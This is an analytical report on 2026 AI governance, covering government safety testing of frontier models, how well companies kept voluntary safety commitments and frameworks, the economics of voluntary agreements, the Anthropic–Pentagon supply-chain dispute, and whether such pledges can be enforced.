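Fable 5 was suspended in June 2026 after the American government imposed export controls in response to the bypass that Amazon's researchers had found. The controls came three days after the model's launch on 9 June. The American government and UK AISI had tested its safeguards before the launch, and Anthropic had gone ahead. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that official, private and internal testers had together spent thousands of hours on the safeguards, and that none had found a universal jailbreak, meaning a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour.

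The official testers may have missed something important, or they may have been right that such narrow bypasses were tolerable. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) supports the second view, since much weaker models reproduced the demonstration that had caused alarm in the company's own tests. Anthropic has the most to gain from this result, but anyone with access to the other models could check it.

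Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless programming requests. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, judged both extraordinarily strong. The government's intervention clearly changed the product, but the testing agreement at most contributed to that change, since a private company reported the technique and the pressure came from export law.

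Other possible examples are weaker still. OpenAI limited the first launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, but neither side has publicly linked that request to a test result. Anthropic initially gave Mythos Preview only to selected organizations, but it announced the model on 7 April 2026, before UK AISI published its evaluation. Anthropic may have seen the institute's results privately before the announcement, but its own tests could also have been reason enough for caution.

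Unpublished results make it hard to judge the effect of testing. Outsiders couldn't distinguish a two-week delay caused by a government warning from an ordinary schedule change, or a launch that went ahead despite a warning from any other launch. Companies are also more likely to describe a flaw they fixed than one they chose not to fix, so the published examples probably make testing look more influential than it is. But some delays could be successes that neither side wants to publicize.

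A documented fix doesn't show whether the company would have found the flaw by itself. OpenAI reported more than 5,000 hours of testing across three campaigns on its biological safeguards, along with work by other outside testers, so some of the flaws UK AISI found might have been discovered anyway. The case for government influence is stronger for the two ChatGPT Agent vulnerabilities, because the product was already public and OpenAI had not caught them.

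Governments could make these questions easier to answer without helping attackers. After a company has fixed a problem, governments could publish the date testers received the model, how long they had it, which version they tested, how many serious issues they found, and whether the company changed the product or its release date. OpenAI's account of 2025 includes several of these details and little that would help an attacker.

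## Have companies kept their voluntary commitments?

Companies have mostly kept the promises that take little effort and that anyone can check, such as publishing what a new model can do. Their record on security is worse, and several have weakened their most demanding promise, to stop work on a model they cannot make safe. Nobody has yet measured how much of their good conduct would have happened without the promises.

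### Scoring the 2023 White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the most thorough check of the 2023 commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from a passage in the White House text, and applied them to all 16 signatories. For each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator, they searched the company's own publications up to 31 December 2024. Two researchers scored every pair independently and agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team then discussed the rest. Much of the disagreement came from the vague wording of the commitments.

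On average, companies satisfied 53% of the 30 indicators. OpenAI satisfied the most, with 25 (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, satisfied four (13%). Average scores varied more between commitments than between companies.

| Commitment | Average score | Detail behind the score |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarking | 92% | Companies whose main models produce no audio or images got full marks by default |
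| Public reporting | 64% | All 16 described their models' capabilities, but only five reported tests for severe risks |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they empower a trust and safety team |
| Information sharing | 53% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they share non-public information with the government |
| Red-teaming | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every risk on the White House list |
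| Society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Security of model weights | 23% | Most companies scored zero |

OpenAI and Anthropic earned their points for sharing information with the government because of their 2024 testing agreements, which were also voluntary.

### How one score arises

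Model-weight security, the weakest commitment, has three indicators. A company must show that it has security controls specifically for its weights, runs a programme to detect insider threats, and limits access to the weights to staff who need it for their jobs.

Anthropic scored two points out of three, or 67%. It earned the first point by describing protections such as two-party controls, which stop an employee from acting alone, and the second because its safety policy mentioned an insider risk programme. It missed the third because the policy discussed tools for managing access without specifying that they restricted access to the model weights. OpenAI also scored 67%. It described a service that controls access to its weights but did not describe an insider risk programme.

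Wang and colleagues give two average scores for the commitment on model-weight security, 17% in their summary and 23% in their detailed results. The averages differ because the detailed results give Palantir full marks by default, since it does not appear to develop frontier models, while the summary counts it as zero. Model-weight security has the lowest average of the commitments by either figure.

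Anthropic may well have limited access to its weights all along, and one more sentence in its policy could have earned it the third point. The study measures what companies disclose, so a zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Except in the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish such evidence. A company with excellent but secret security would score badly, and it might have good reason not to publish the details, since they could help a thief.

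Salesforce reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises but got no point for them because it had not shown that they covered the required risks. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with child safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers credited constructive steps even when a company's other conduct contradicted them. They also ignored leaks and press reports, so a company that wrote persuasively about weak safeguards could score well.

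Even so, the low scores on security still matter. For each of the three points, at least one company earned it by publishing evidence, which suggests that the others could disclose more without endangering their models. Wang and colleagues recommend that, six months after making a commitment, companies publish a report on what they did about each part. Anthropic already had a web page matching its actions to its commitments. If every signatory had one, researchers could spend more of their time judging the evidence instead of looking for it.

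### Who published a framework after Seoul?

The Seoul promise to publish a frontier safety framework is easier to check, because a framework is either public or not. The deadline was 10 February 2025, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technologies. A METR list dated 8 February 2025 included frameworks from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI.

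Publishing a document did not necessarily fulfill the whole promise. According to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), the watchdog group The Midas Project tracked the original 16 signatories and concluded that most had missed at least one part of the promise. The group named Meta and xAI, which were on METR's list, and Mistral AI, which had published nothing.

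By December 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published frameworks. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Of the other two, IBM had only summarized its existing AI governance, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight signatories failed to keep the promise, which matches METR's list if IBM and Samsung count as failures. All three Chinese signatories were among the eight.

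The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers evidence up to 3 June 2026, found that two of the companies, Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai), still had not published a framework more than two years after promising one. Five months later, Mistral signed the Paris Call.

### What the frameworks contain

The Seoul companies had promised to set risk thresholds and to stop developing or deploying a model they could not keep below those thresholds. Many of the published frameworks leave out part of this. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares the 12 frameworks available in December 2025, found capability thresholds in nine, conditions for halting deployment in nine and conditions for halting development in eight. Only six companies had all three: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Cohere had none.

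Even a framework with every element can be hard to apply. Under OpenAI's, for example, a model reaches the "High" level of biological risk if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Testers have to decide what counts as meaningful. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, drawing on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low. The paper acknowledges that low scores may be natural in such a young field, but concludes that the frameworks' wording is often too vague to show whether a company has kept its commitments.

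In the AI Safety Index, seven outside experts graded nine companies from A to F, using 37 indicators in six areas. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The experts found that the companies' safety frameworks rarely contain numerical thresholds and often leave unclear who can stop a release. For instance, OpenAI's leadership can overrule its Safety Advisory Group, and xAI has no procedure that links crossing a threshold to a decision about deployment.

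A poor overall grade in the index doesn't prove that a company has broken a promise. Only one of the 37 indicators directly concerns the Seoul commitments, and another covers whether a company supports a ban on developing superintelligence, which none had promised to do. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it relies mainly on public information and cannot verify what companies report. Its findings on the frameworks are more useful here than its overall ranking, because anyone can check them against the documents.

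### When a company rewrites its promise

Companies write their own frameworks, and all 12 in METR's comparison provide for updates. Updates are reasonable, since a test designed for a 2023 model may be useless for a 2026 one, but a company can also use an update to remove a promise before having to act on it.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the most important case because it was the first such framework and influenced the others. The original September 2023 version set out safety levels with safeguards for each. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes its central promise, that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures could not keep up. The promise did not depend on what competitors did.

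Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and removed that commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now begins with recommendations for the whole industry, which the company does not commit to following alone. Anthropic will consider a pause in some circumstances, depending partly on its competitors. The policy also provides for a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and external review of those reports. Anthropic kept this structure in version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions since 2023, five of them from 2026, so anyone checking Anthropic's conduct must know which version applied at the time.

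The company has given two different explanations for the change. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said the change resulted from more than two years' experience and was intended to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* quotes a statement to Business Insider in which the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. The first explanation fits the new reports and reviews, but only the second explains why the company dropped the pause.

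A serious argument for that second explanation is that if Anthropic stopped training while less careful companies continued, those companies would soon have the most capable models, and the world might be no safer. A company that believes this should say so, because outsiders might otherwise rely on a pause that will never happen.

Critics reply that outsiders had relied on the commitment for years. One participant in the online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, and urged him to hold the company accountable. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers consider the commitment broken. He asks why anyone else should make such a promise if Anthropic cannot.

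The critics have the better argument about the promise itself. Anthropic already had competitors in 2023, and a promise to pause alone matters only when others carry on. That does not mean Anthropic broke the old policy while it was in force, which would have meant training or deploying a model without the safeguards required at the time. The revision withdrew the promise. For anyone who had counted on the pause, this has much the same practical result as breaking it, but the distinction matters when comparing companies' records.

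The new version is easier to check in some respects, because outsiders can see whether a risk report has been published and externally reviewed. They could test the old promise only in an emergency. But Anthropic gave up a strong restraint on its conduct in exchange for more disclosure, and disclosure alone will not stop a dangerous project.

The index's reviewers concluded that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned their pause commitments. Together with Anthropic, they are four of the six companies whose frameworks had all three Seoul elements in METR's comparison. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have a lasting replacement.

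Some of the new terms allow a company to relax its safeguards if competitors do not apply similar ones. Such a clause may be sensible for the company that writes it, but if several companies have one, a single careless developer can allow all the others to lower their standards. By mid-2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, but only if other leading developers, including Chinese ones, stopped at the same time on terms everyone could verify.

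Tracking of the Seoul commitments largely misses this change. The index still accurately lists Anthropic as a signatory with a published and substantially implemented framework, but a policy of only considering a pause is hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise to stop.

### Would companies have done the same anyway?

Even a perfect score would not show that a commitment had changed a company's behavior. Wang and colleagues gave Salesforce the point for protecting children partly because of a task force documented in 2019, four years before it made the White House commitments. They gave Anthropic the same point for reporting child sexual abuse material to the national clearinghouse, which US law already required online services to do when they found it. Every company earned the point for describing its models' capabilities, which companies have to do anyway to sell them.

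The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed in September. The two extra months are unlikely to explain such a large gap. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were closer to the first group's existing business practices. The White House had started with the leading developers, which had the largest safety teams and the most information to publish about them.

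The Seoul commitments raise the same problem. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, notes that the commitments drew on frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted. Those three companies were therefore promising to keep doing something they already did.

It would help to compare signatories with non-signatories, and the AI Safety Index allows a rough comparison because it includes two companies that did not sign in Seoul.

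| Company | Signed in Seoul | Framework before Seoul | Framework by June 2026 | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | B- |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes | C |
| Meta | Yes | No | Yes | C- |
| xAI | Yes | No | Yes | D |
| Z.ai | Yes | No | No | D- |
| Mistral | Yes | No | No | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | No | D- |
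| DeepSeek | No | No | No | F |

There are far too few companies to conclude whether signing made a difference. Five of the seven signatories had a framework, and neither of the two non-signatories did. Excluding the three signatories that already had one, the result is two out of four against none out of two. Both non-signatories are also Chinese and work under different laws, so something other than signing could explain the difference. Z.ai and Mistral, which signed and then published nothing, received the same grades as the two companies that never signed.

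The timing of the frameworks is better evidence that the Seoul promise had some effect. Five of the eight companies on METR's February 2025 list had no framework when they signed, and several published theirs within days of the deadline. Without a deadline, companies as different as Amazon, G42 and xAI would be unlikely to finish such documents in the same few weeks. The promise probably led some companies to write frameworks, or at least to finish them sooner. The publication dates don't show whether the frameworks changed how anyone built or released a model.

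A stronger study would combine both comparisons. Researchers would score signatories and similar non-signatories before the promise and again a year or two later, then compare the changes. Suppose the signatories rose from 40% to 60% while the others rose from 30% to 45%. The signatories improved by 20 points and the others by 15, so the promise might explain the five-point difference. This assumes that both groups would have improved by the same amount without the promise. The researchers would also need evidence of conduct inside the companies, since a promise might only lead signatories to publish more about what they already did.

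California now requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. A framework that appears or improves in 2026 may therefore result more from the law than from the Seoul commitments, and the two effects can no longer be cleanly separated.

The White House accord offers a new chance to test whether voluntary commitments change what companies do, because Microsoft and Amazon did not sign it. If the six signatories hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026 and those two do not, it will be reasonable to argue that the accord made a difference. Even then, Anthropic would be a weak example, because it had already committed to external review in February, seven months before Trump signed the accord.

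## Why do companies and governments sign agreements with little legal force?

Companies sign because the promises usually require little of them and may help them avoid a stricter law, and because governments can offer publicity, contracts and other benefits. Governments sign because a company can give them information and access within weeks, while a law can take years. Economists who study pollution worked out much of this reasoning in the 1990s, and most of it applies to AI.

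### The regulatory threat

A regulatory threat is the prospect of binding law if voluntary action fails. Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, modelled a regulator and a polluter who bargain while the legislature might act. They followed it with *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998), subtitled "Good or Bad News for Environmental Protection?". In the simplest version of the argument, a company prefers the voluntary agreement when:

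cost of the agreement < probability of a law × cost of the law

Suppose that keeping an agreement would cost a company $10 million and complying with a law would cost it $40 million. If the law has a 50% chance of passing, its expected cost is $20 million, so the company signs. If the chance is 20%, the expected cost is only $8 million, and the company does better by refusing unless signing brings other benefits worth more than $2 million. At a 25% chance, the law's expected cost equals the cost of the agreement.

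This assumes that signing removes the risk of a law, which no government can guarantee. If signing cuts the chance of a law from 50% to 30%, the company's expected saving is 20% of 40, or 8, and it should refuse. It should sign if the chance falls to 20%, because the expected saving is 12.

The law in this example costs four times as much as the agreement. Segerson and Miceli note that voluntary agreements can give companies more flexibility and reduce administrative costs. If that explains the whole difference, the public gets the same protection for less money. But an agreement may also cost less because it requires less of companies, which would leave the public with less protection. It is impossible to tell which explanation is right from a company's decision to sign, since it could have signed for either reason.

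The government also weighs an agreement against the chance of passing a law. If a law would give the public 60 units of benefit, a 50% chance of passing it is worth 30, and officials should accept any agreement worth more than that. At a 20% chance, they should accept anything worth more than 12. A weak threat of legislation therefore reduces both what companies will offer and what a sensible government will settle for.

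*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) describes how companies can prevent a law by making voluntary improvements before anyone bargains with them. Campaigning for a law takes time and money. Suppose a law would be worth 30 to campaigners and the campaign would cost 20. They would campaign, for a net gain of 10. If the industry first makes voluntary improvements worth 12 to them, the law would add only 18, which is less than the cost of the campaign. The campaigners gain 12 instead of 10, and the companies avoid the law. Maxwell and colleagues also found that American companies reduced toxic releases when membership of conservation groups, their measure of the threat of a law, rose.

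That good result depends on people knowing what the improvements are worth. Anyone can, in principle, measure a chemical release, but few outsiders can judge an AI company's internal controls. A company could therefore discourage a campaign with improvements that look more valuable than they are.

The White House accord is also puzzling under this model, because Trump opposed federal legislation and Congress was deadlocked, so the six companies had little reason to accept expensive promises to avoid a federal law. Either the accord cost them little or they expected something else from it. Both explanations are plausible, since companies had already taken or promised some of the steps. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) describes programmes in which governments offer modest help and good publicity to companies that meet certain goals. Lyon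 argues that such programmes may be weak tools that governments use when political opposition rules out stronger ones, rather than the efficient way to pre-empt regulation that earlier economists had considered them. A signing ceremony is therefore poor evidence that the companies feared a law.

### The temptation to let others sign

When there are several companies, each can hope that the others will do enough to prevent the law. Suppose there are six, with the same costs as before. The chance of a law is 50% if nobody signs, and each signature lowers it by eight percentage points. The table gives one company's expected total cost.

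| | It signs | It stays out |
|---|---|---|
| None of the other five sign | 26.8 | 20 |
| All of the other five sign | 10.8 | 4 |

Whatever the others do, each company does better by staying out, because signing costs it 10 and saves it only 3.2. But if all six stay out, each bears a cost of 20, almost twice as much as if all had signed. Economists call it free-riding when a company benefits from others' efforts without contributing.

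A joint signing can change the calculation. If the government says it will drop its bill only if all six companies sign, each company knows that its refusal would end the agreement, so it compares 10 with 20. But any one of them can then demand weaker terms.

Governments may not need every company to take part in an agreement. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, modelled an industry that had to meet a collective emissions target or face a tax. They found that some companies still have reason to take part despite free-riding. Suppose that there are six companies, that meeting the target costs 60 in total however many share the work, and that failure brings back the 50% chance of a law, with an expected cost of 20 for each company. If four companies took part, they would pay 15 each. If one of them left, the other three would have to pay 20 each and would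 gain nothing by continuing, so the agreement would collapse and the company that left would face the same risk of a law. All four therefore stay, even though the other two pay nothing.

Participants in a voluntary agreement can make up for those who stay out more easily when the problem is pollution than when it is AI. If four factories cut their emissions enough, the air is as clean as if six had made smaller cuts. But extra care by four AI developers does not make a fifth developer's model safe. The signatories of the White House accord therefore cannot make up for the absence of Microsoft and Amazon by taking more care themselves.

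A company can also free-ride by signing and then not doing the work. Suppose it saves 9 by spending 1 on paperwork instead of 10 on real controls. If an auditor has a 60% chance of exposing this, and exposure would cost the company 20 in lost customers and political goodwill, the expected penalty is 12, which is more than the company saves by cheating. An audit can also reassure honest companies that their competitors are doing their share. Both effects depend on someone outside the company learning the result. Under the accord, the auditor reports its findings to the company's own directors, which discourages cheating much less than publishing them would.

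### What each side gains

Avoiding a law is only one possible benefit for companies. Delmas and Terlaak, in *A Framework for Analyzing Environmental Voluntary Agreements*, add that companies can use such agreements to develop skills before their competitors do and to show customers that they behave responsibly. Regulators get a way to protect the environment that is less confrontational and less costly than issuing orders.

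AI companies gain in four main ways:

- **Reputation.** Customers can rarely judge a model's safety for themselves, so an association with a government may reassure them. The signatories of the accord appeared with the president, and those of the Paris Call with several heads of government. It is much less clear how many customers noticed.
- **Early feedback.** Government testers can find flaws that a company has missed, as they did in ChatGPT Agent.
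- **Influence over standards.** Companies helped to draft the White House accord and reviewed the federal testing framework.
- **Public business.** A company that helps a department to explore uses of AI learns what the department needs, which is useful when the department later chooses a supplier.

The evidence is strongest for early feedback, because both the flaws and the repairs are documented. The value of influence is harder to establish, because nobody outside the negotiations knows what the texts would have said without the companies' involvement.

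Governments mainly want information and access to unreleased models, and testing agreements have given them both. Voluntary agreements can also take effect faster than legislation. The European Union's AI Act entered into force more than three years after the European Commission proposed it in April 2021, while the first deadlines under the White House accord fall three months after the signing. But voluntary agreements can also lapse quickly, as UK AISI found when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it for testing.

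### Safety and adoption in the UK memoranda

The UK's memoranda with AI companies put safety research and commercial adoption in the same document. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, and Dario Amodei signed the first on 13 February 2025. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) is about a page long and covers several kinds of cooperation:

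- exploring how AI tools could improve people's access to government information and services online;
- continuing research with UK AISI on the capabilities and security risks of AI systems;
- using AI to advance science, and securing the supply chain for advanced AI;
- supporting British startups and universities with Anthropic's systems;
- using Anthropic's Economic Index, which draws on data about how people use its models, to inform policy.

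Only one paragraph in this list covers safety research, and even it says the two sides will reduce risks "to enable the significant AI opportunities". Anthropic's announcement likewise said the collaboration would focus on how its model Claude could improve public services.

By its own terms, the memorandum is "voluntary, not legally binding" and does not prejudice future procurement decisions. The same department later selected Anthropic to help build and test an AI assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website, starting with help for people looking for work. Anthropic describes the project as building on the memorandum. The case shows how an agreement with no commercial obligations can lead to public business, which gives a company a good reason to sign. It does not show that Anthropic was selected because of the memorandum or that the selection was unfair.

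The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) followed in July and also covered both the use of AI in public services and the sharing of technical information with UK AISI. The December 2025 memorandum with Google DeepMind combined safety research with work on science and public services. Other governments have adopted the format. The Australian Government (2026) signed a memorandum with Anthropic whose stated goals are to capture the opportunities of AI, spread the benefits and keep Australians safe.

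Covering safety and adoption in one agreement helps a government with little power over American developers, because a company that wants to work with British ministries has more reason to stay on good terms with British testers. But UK AISI belongs to the department that promotes AI adoption and chose Anthropic for GOV.UK. If the institute found a serious problem in a supplier's model, publishing it could embarrass its own department. No public evidence suggests that this has affected a test, but separate documents for safety and adoption would make each side's obligations clearer.

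### When refusing is expensive

A company may be legally free to refuse a government's terms and still suffer serious consequences for refusing. The clearest example is Anthropic's dispute with the US defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The dispute was over the terms on which the department could use Claude, not a safety pledge, but the same administration later asked Anthropic to sign the White House accord.

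According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the defence department awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the department prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn, the department asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

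On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it did not, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude a supplier from sensitive systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that using Anthropic's products was dangerous and the second implied that the department needed them.

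Anthropic refused, and on 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to stop all business with the company. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal with the department. A company that refuses alone can lose business to a competitor without changing what the government can do.

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. On this view, the restrictions were unnecessary, and a private company should not have been enforcing them. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department,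 said Anthropic had expected officials to call it in real time for permission to make an exception. He also warned that the company might disable or alter Claude during a military operation.

Anthropic said it was not trying to make military decisions. It considered Claude too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare, and argued that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. The company also submitted evidence that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once the department has deployed it, and the government did not rebut that evidence in the California case.

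Hegseth had relied on two laws, so the dispute went to two courts, which reached opposite conclusions. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it due process and misused one of the laws. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

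On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law, two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop it from performing national security tasks (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority also rejected the retaliation claim. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the May hearing, she had called Hegseth's decision a spectacular overreach, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

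The department can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and excluding it from defence work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to the request because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

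It is hard to believe that fear of sabotage was the government's only motive, because its conduct looks more like pressure in a negotiation than the treatment of a suspected saboteur. Lin noted that Michael emailed Amodei on 4 March, a day after the formal designation, to say that they were "very close" to a contract. In April, senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model.

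The department still has a reasonable concern about depending on a supplier that disagrees with its plans. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a Trump-aligned think tank, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty this creates for military operations. That is a good argument for choosing another supplier, which Lin agreed the department was free to do, but it does not explain why a contractor should have to stop using Claude for work unrelated to the military.

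The dispute shows that the simple model should also include the cost of refusing. In the earlier example, at a 20% chance of a law, the company would refuse an agreement that cost 10 because the expected cost of the law was only 8. If it also expected to lose government business worth 5, refusing would cost 13, and it would sign. Such pressure does not always work. Anthropic kept its two restrictions even though it estimated that the government's measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

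Amodei signed the White House accord four days after the appeals court ruled against his company. Nothing shows that the ruling influenced him, and Anthropic had already committed to outside review of its risk reports. But Michael later took part in the meeting that produced the accord's deadlines. Anthropic now argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. If the ruling stands, a developer that receives a "voluntary" request from the US government will have to consider how the government could punish it in other areas for refusing.

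## Can these agreements be enforced?

Courts are unlikely to order an AI company to do what it promised in the White House accord or the Paris Call. Companies face a greater legal risk from making false claims about keeping those promises. A company with no duty to hire an outside auditor may still break the law by falsely telling customers or investors that it has hired one.

### Are any of the agreements contracts?

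In US law, a contract needs terms definite enough for a court to apply, and each side must give or promise something in exchange. The parties do not have to say that they intend to be legally bound, but a clear statement that they do not intend to be bound will normally prevent a contract. English courts consider more directly whether the parties intended legal consequences. Whoever sues must also seek a remedy the court can grant, usually money for a measurable loss.

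The White House accord fails as a contract mainly because Trump promises nothing in exchange for the companies' four steps. Much of its wording is also too vague for a court to apply. Even if a judge found a contract, the government would have to sue and would struggle to show what it had lost. Members of the public could not sue in its place, since US courts rarely let people enforce a government contract merely because they would benefit from it.

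The Paris Call and the British memoranda do not meet the requirement that the parties intend to be legally bound. In the text of the Paris Call published by the Government of the Netherlands, the signatories begin by reaffirming their "shared interest and common responsibility", which is diplomatic language for an aim. The UK's memorandum with Anthropic states that it is not legally binding, which is nearly decisive in an English court.

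Testing agreements are closer to contracts. The developer provides a model, and the government provides expert testing and keeps what it learns confidential. But NIST describes the US agreements as voluntary. If a developer can decline to submit any particular model, lawyers would call its promise of access illusory, meaning that it doesn't commit the developer to anything. The rules on handling a model apply once the developer has handed it over, so a court might enforce the government's duty to protect a model but not the developer's duty to supply one.

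The US testing agreements might be binding, but it is hard to be more definite because their texts do not appear to be public. Outsiders can read the accord, the Paris Call and the UK memoranda, which are the agreements least likely to bind anyone.

### When a broken promise becomes deception

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. To prove deception, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has to show that:

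- a company made a claim, or left out something important;
- this was likely to mislead consumers who were acting reasonably;
- it was material, meaning that it was likely to affect what consumers chose or did.

The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. Only the FTC can enforce this law, so a disappointed customer has to rely on state law.

Privacy policies are the best precedent. In the late 1990s, few American websites were legally required to publish a privacy policy, but the FTC began to treat a published policy as a claim about what the company did with people's data, so a company that broke its own policy had misled its users.

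A 2011 case against Google is even closer to the AI pledges. Google had certified that it followed the Safe Harbor principles, voluntary privacy rules negotiated by American and European officials. The FTC alleged that Google broke those principles and its own privacy policy when it launched a social network called Buzz, and that its certification was therefore false. The settlement required Google to undergo outside privacy audits for 20 years.

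The FTC would find it harder to bring such a case over an AI pledge, for two reasons. First, Google's claims plainly mattered to Buzz users because the service exposed their contacts, but the FTC might struggle to show that anyone chose a chatbot because its developer had an auditor. Second, a company that breaks a promise has not necessarily deceived anyone, since it may have sincerely planned to hire an auditor and failed. The case would be much stronger if the company left the promise on its website after deciding not to keep it.

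Penalties can also be slow. A first deception case usually ends in an order about future conduct, and fines follow if the company violates the order. Facebook accepted an order in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it. State attorneys general can often seek penalties for a first offence under state consumer protection laws. Florida's law, for example, allows up to $10,000 for each willful violation.

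### Do the current investigations and lawsuits rely on voluntary commitments?

None of the main cases of 2026 is publicly known to rest on a promise that an AI company made to a government.

| Case | Main legal basis | Statements or conduct at issue | Commitment to a government cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida against OpenAI and Sam Altman, June | Deceptive practices, negligence, product liability, public nuisance | Advertising, OpenAI's own safety pledges, harm to users | None |
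| Legal nonprofit against OpenAI, September | Computer crime and unfair competition | The Hugging Face attack | None reported |
| FTC demands to OpenAI and Anthropic, October | Consumer protection | Incidents, safeguards, marketing, privacy policies | None reported |
| Eight states against OpenAI, October | Consumer protection | Claims about ChatGPT's safety | None reported |
| California against OpenAI, November | Unfair competition, public nuisance | The Hugging Face attack, assurances about testing | None reported |

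News of the FTC's investigation came on 30 September, the day after the accord was signed. That day, Walker's *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (2026) linked the investigation to security incidents that the companies had not previously disclosed. On 14 October, the agency sent both companies civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena. According to an Axios source cited in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026), each demand runs to more than 50 pages, and the FTC also planned to question top executives. The demands are a way to gather evidence and do not accuse either company of breaking the law. A request about safeguards could well produce documents about the accord, but nothing reported so far shows the FTC treating the accord as a promise to consumers.

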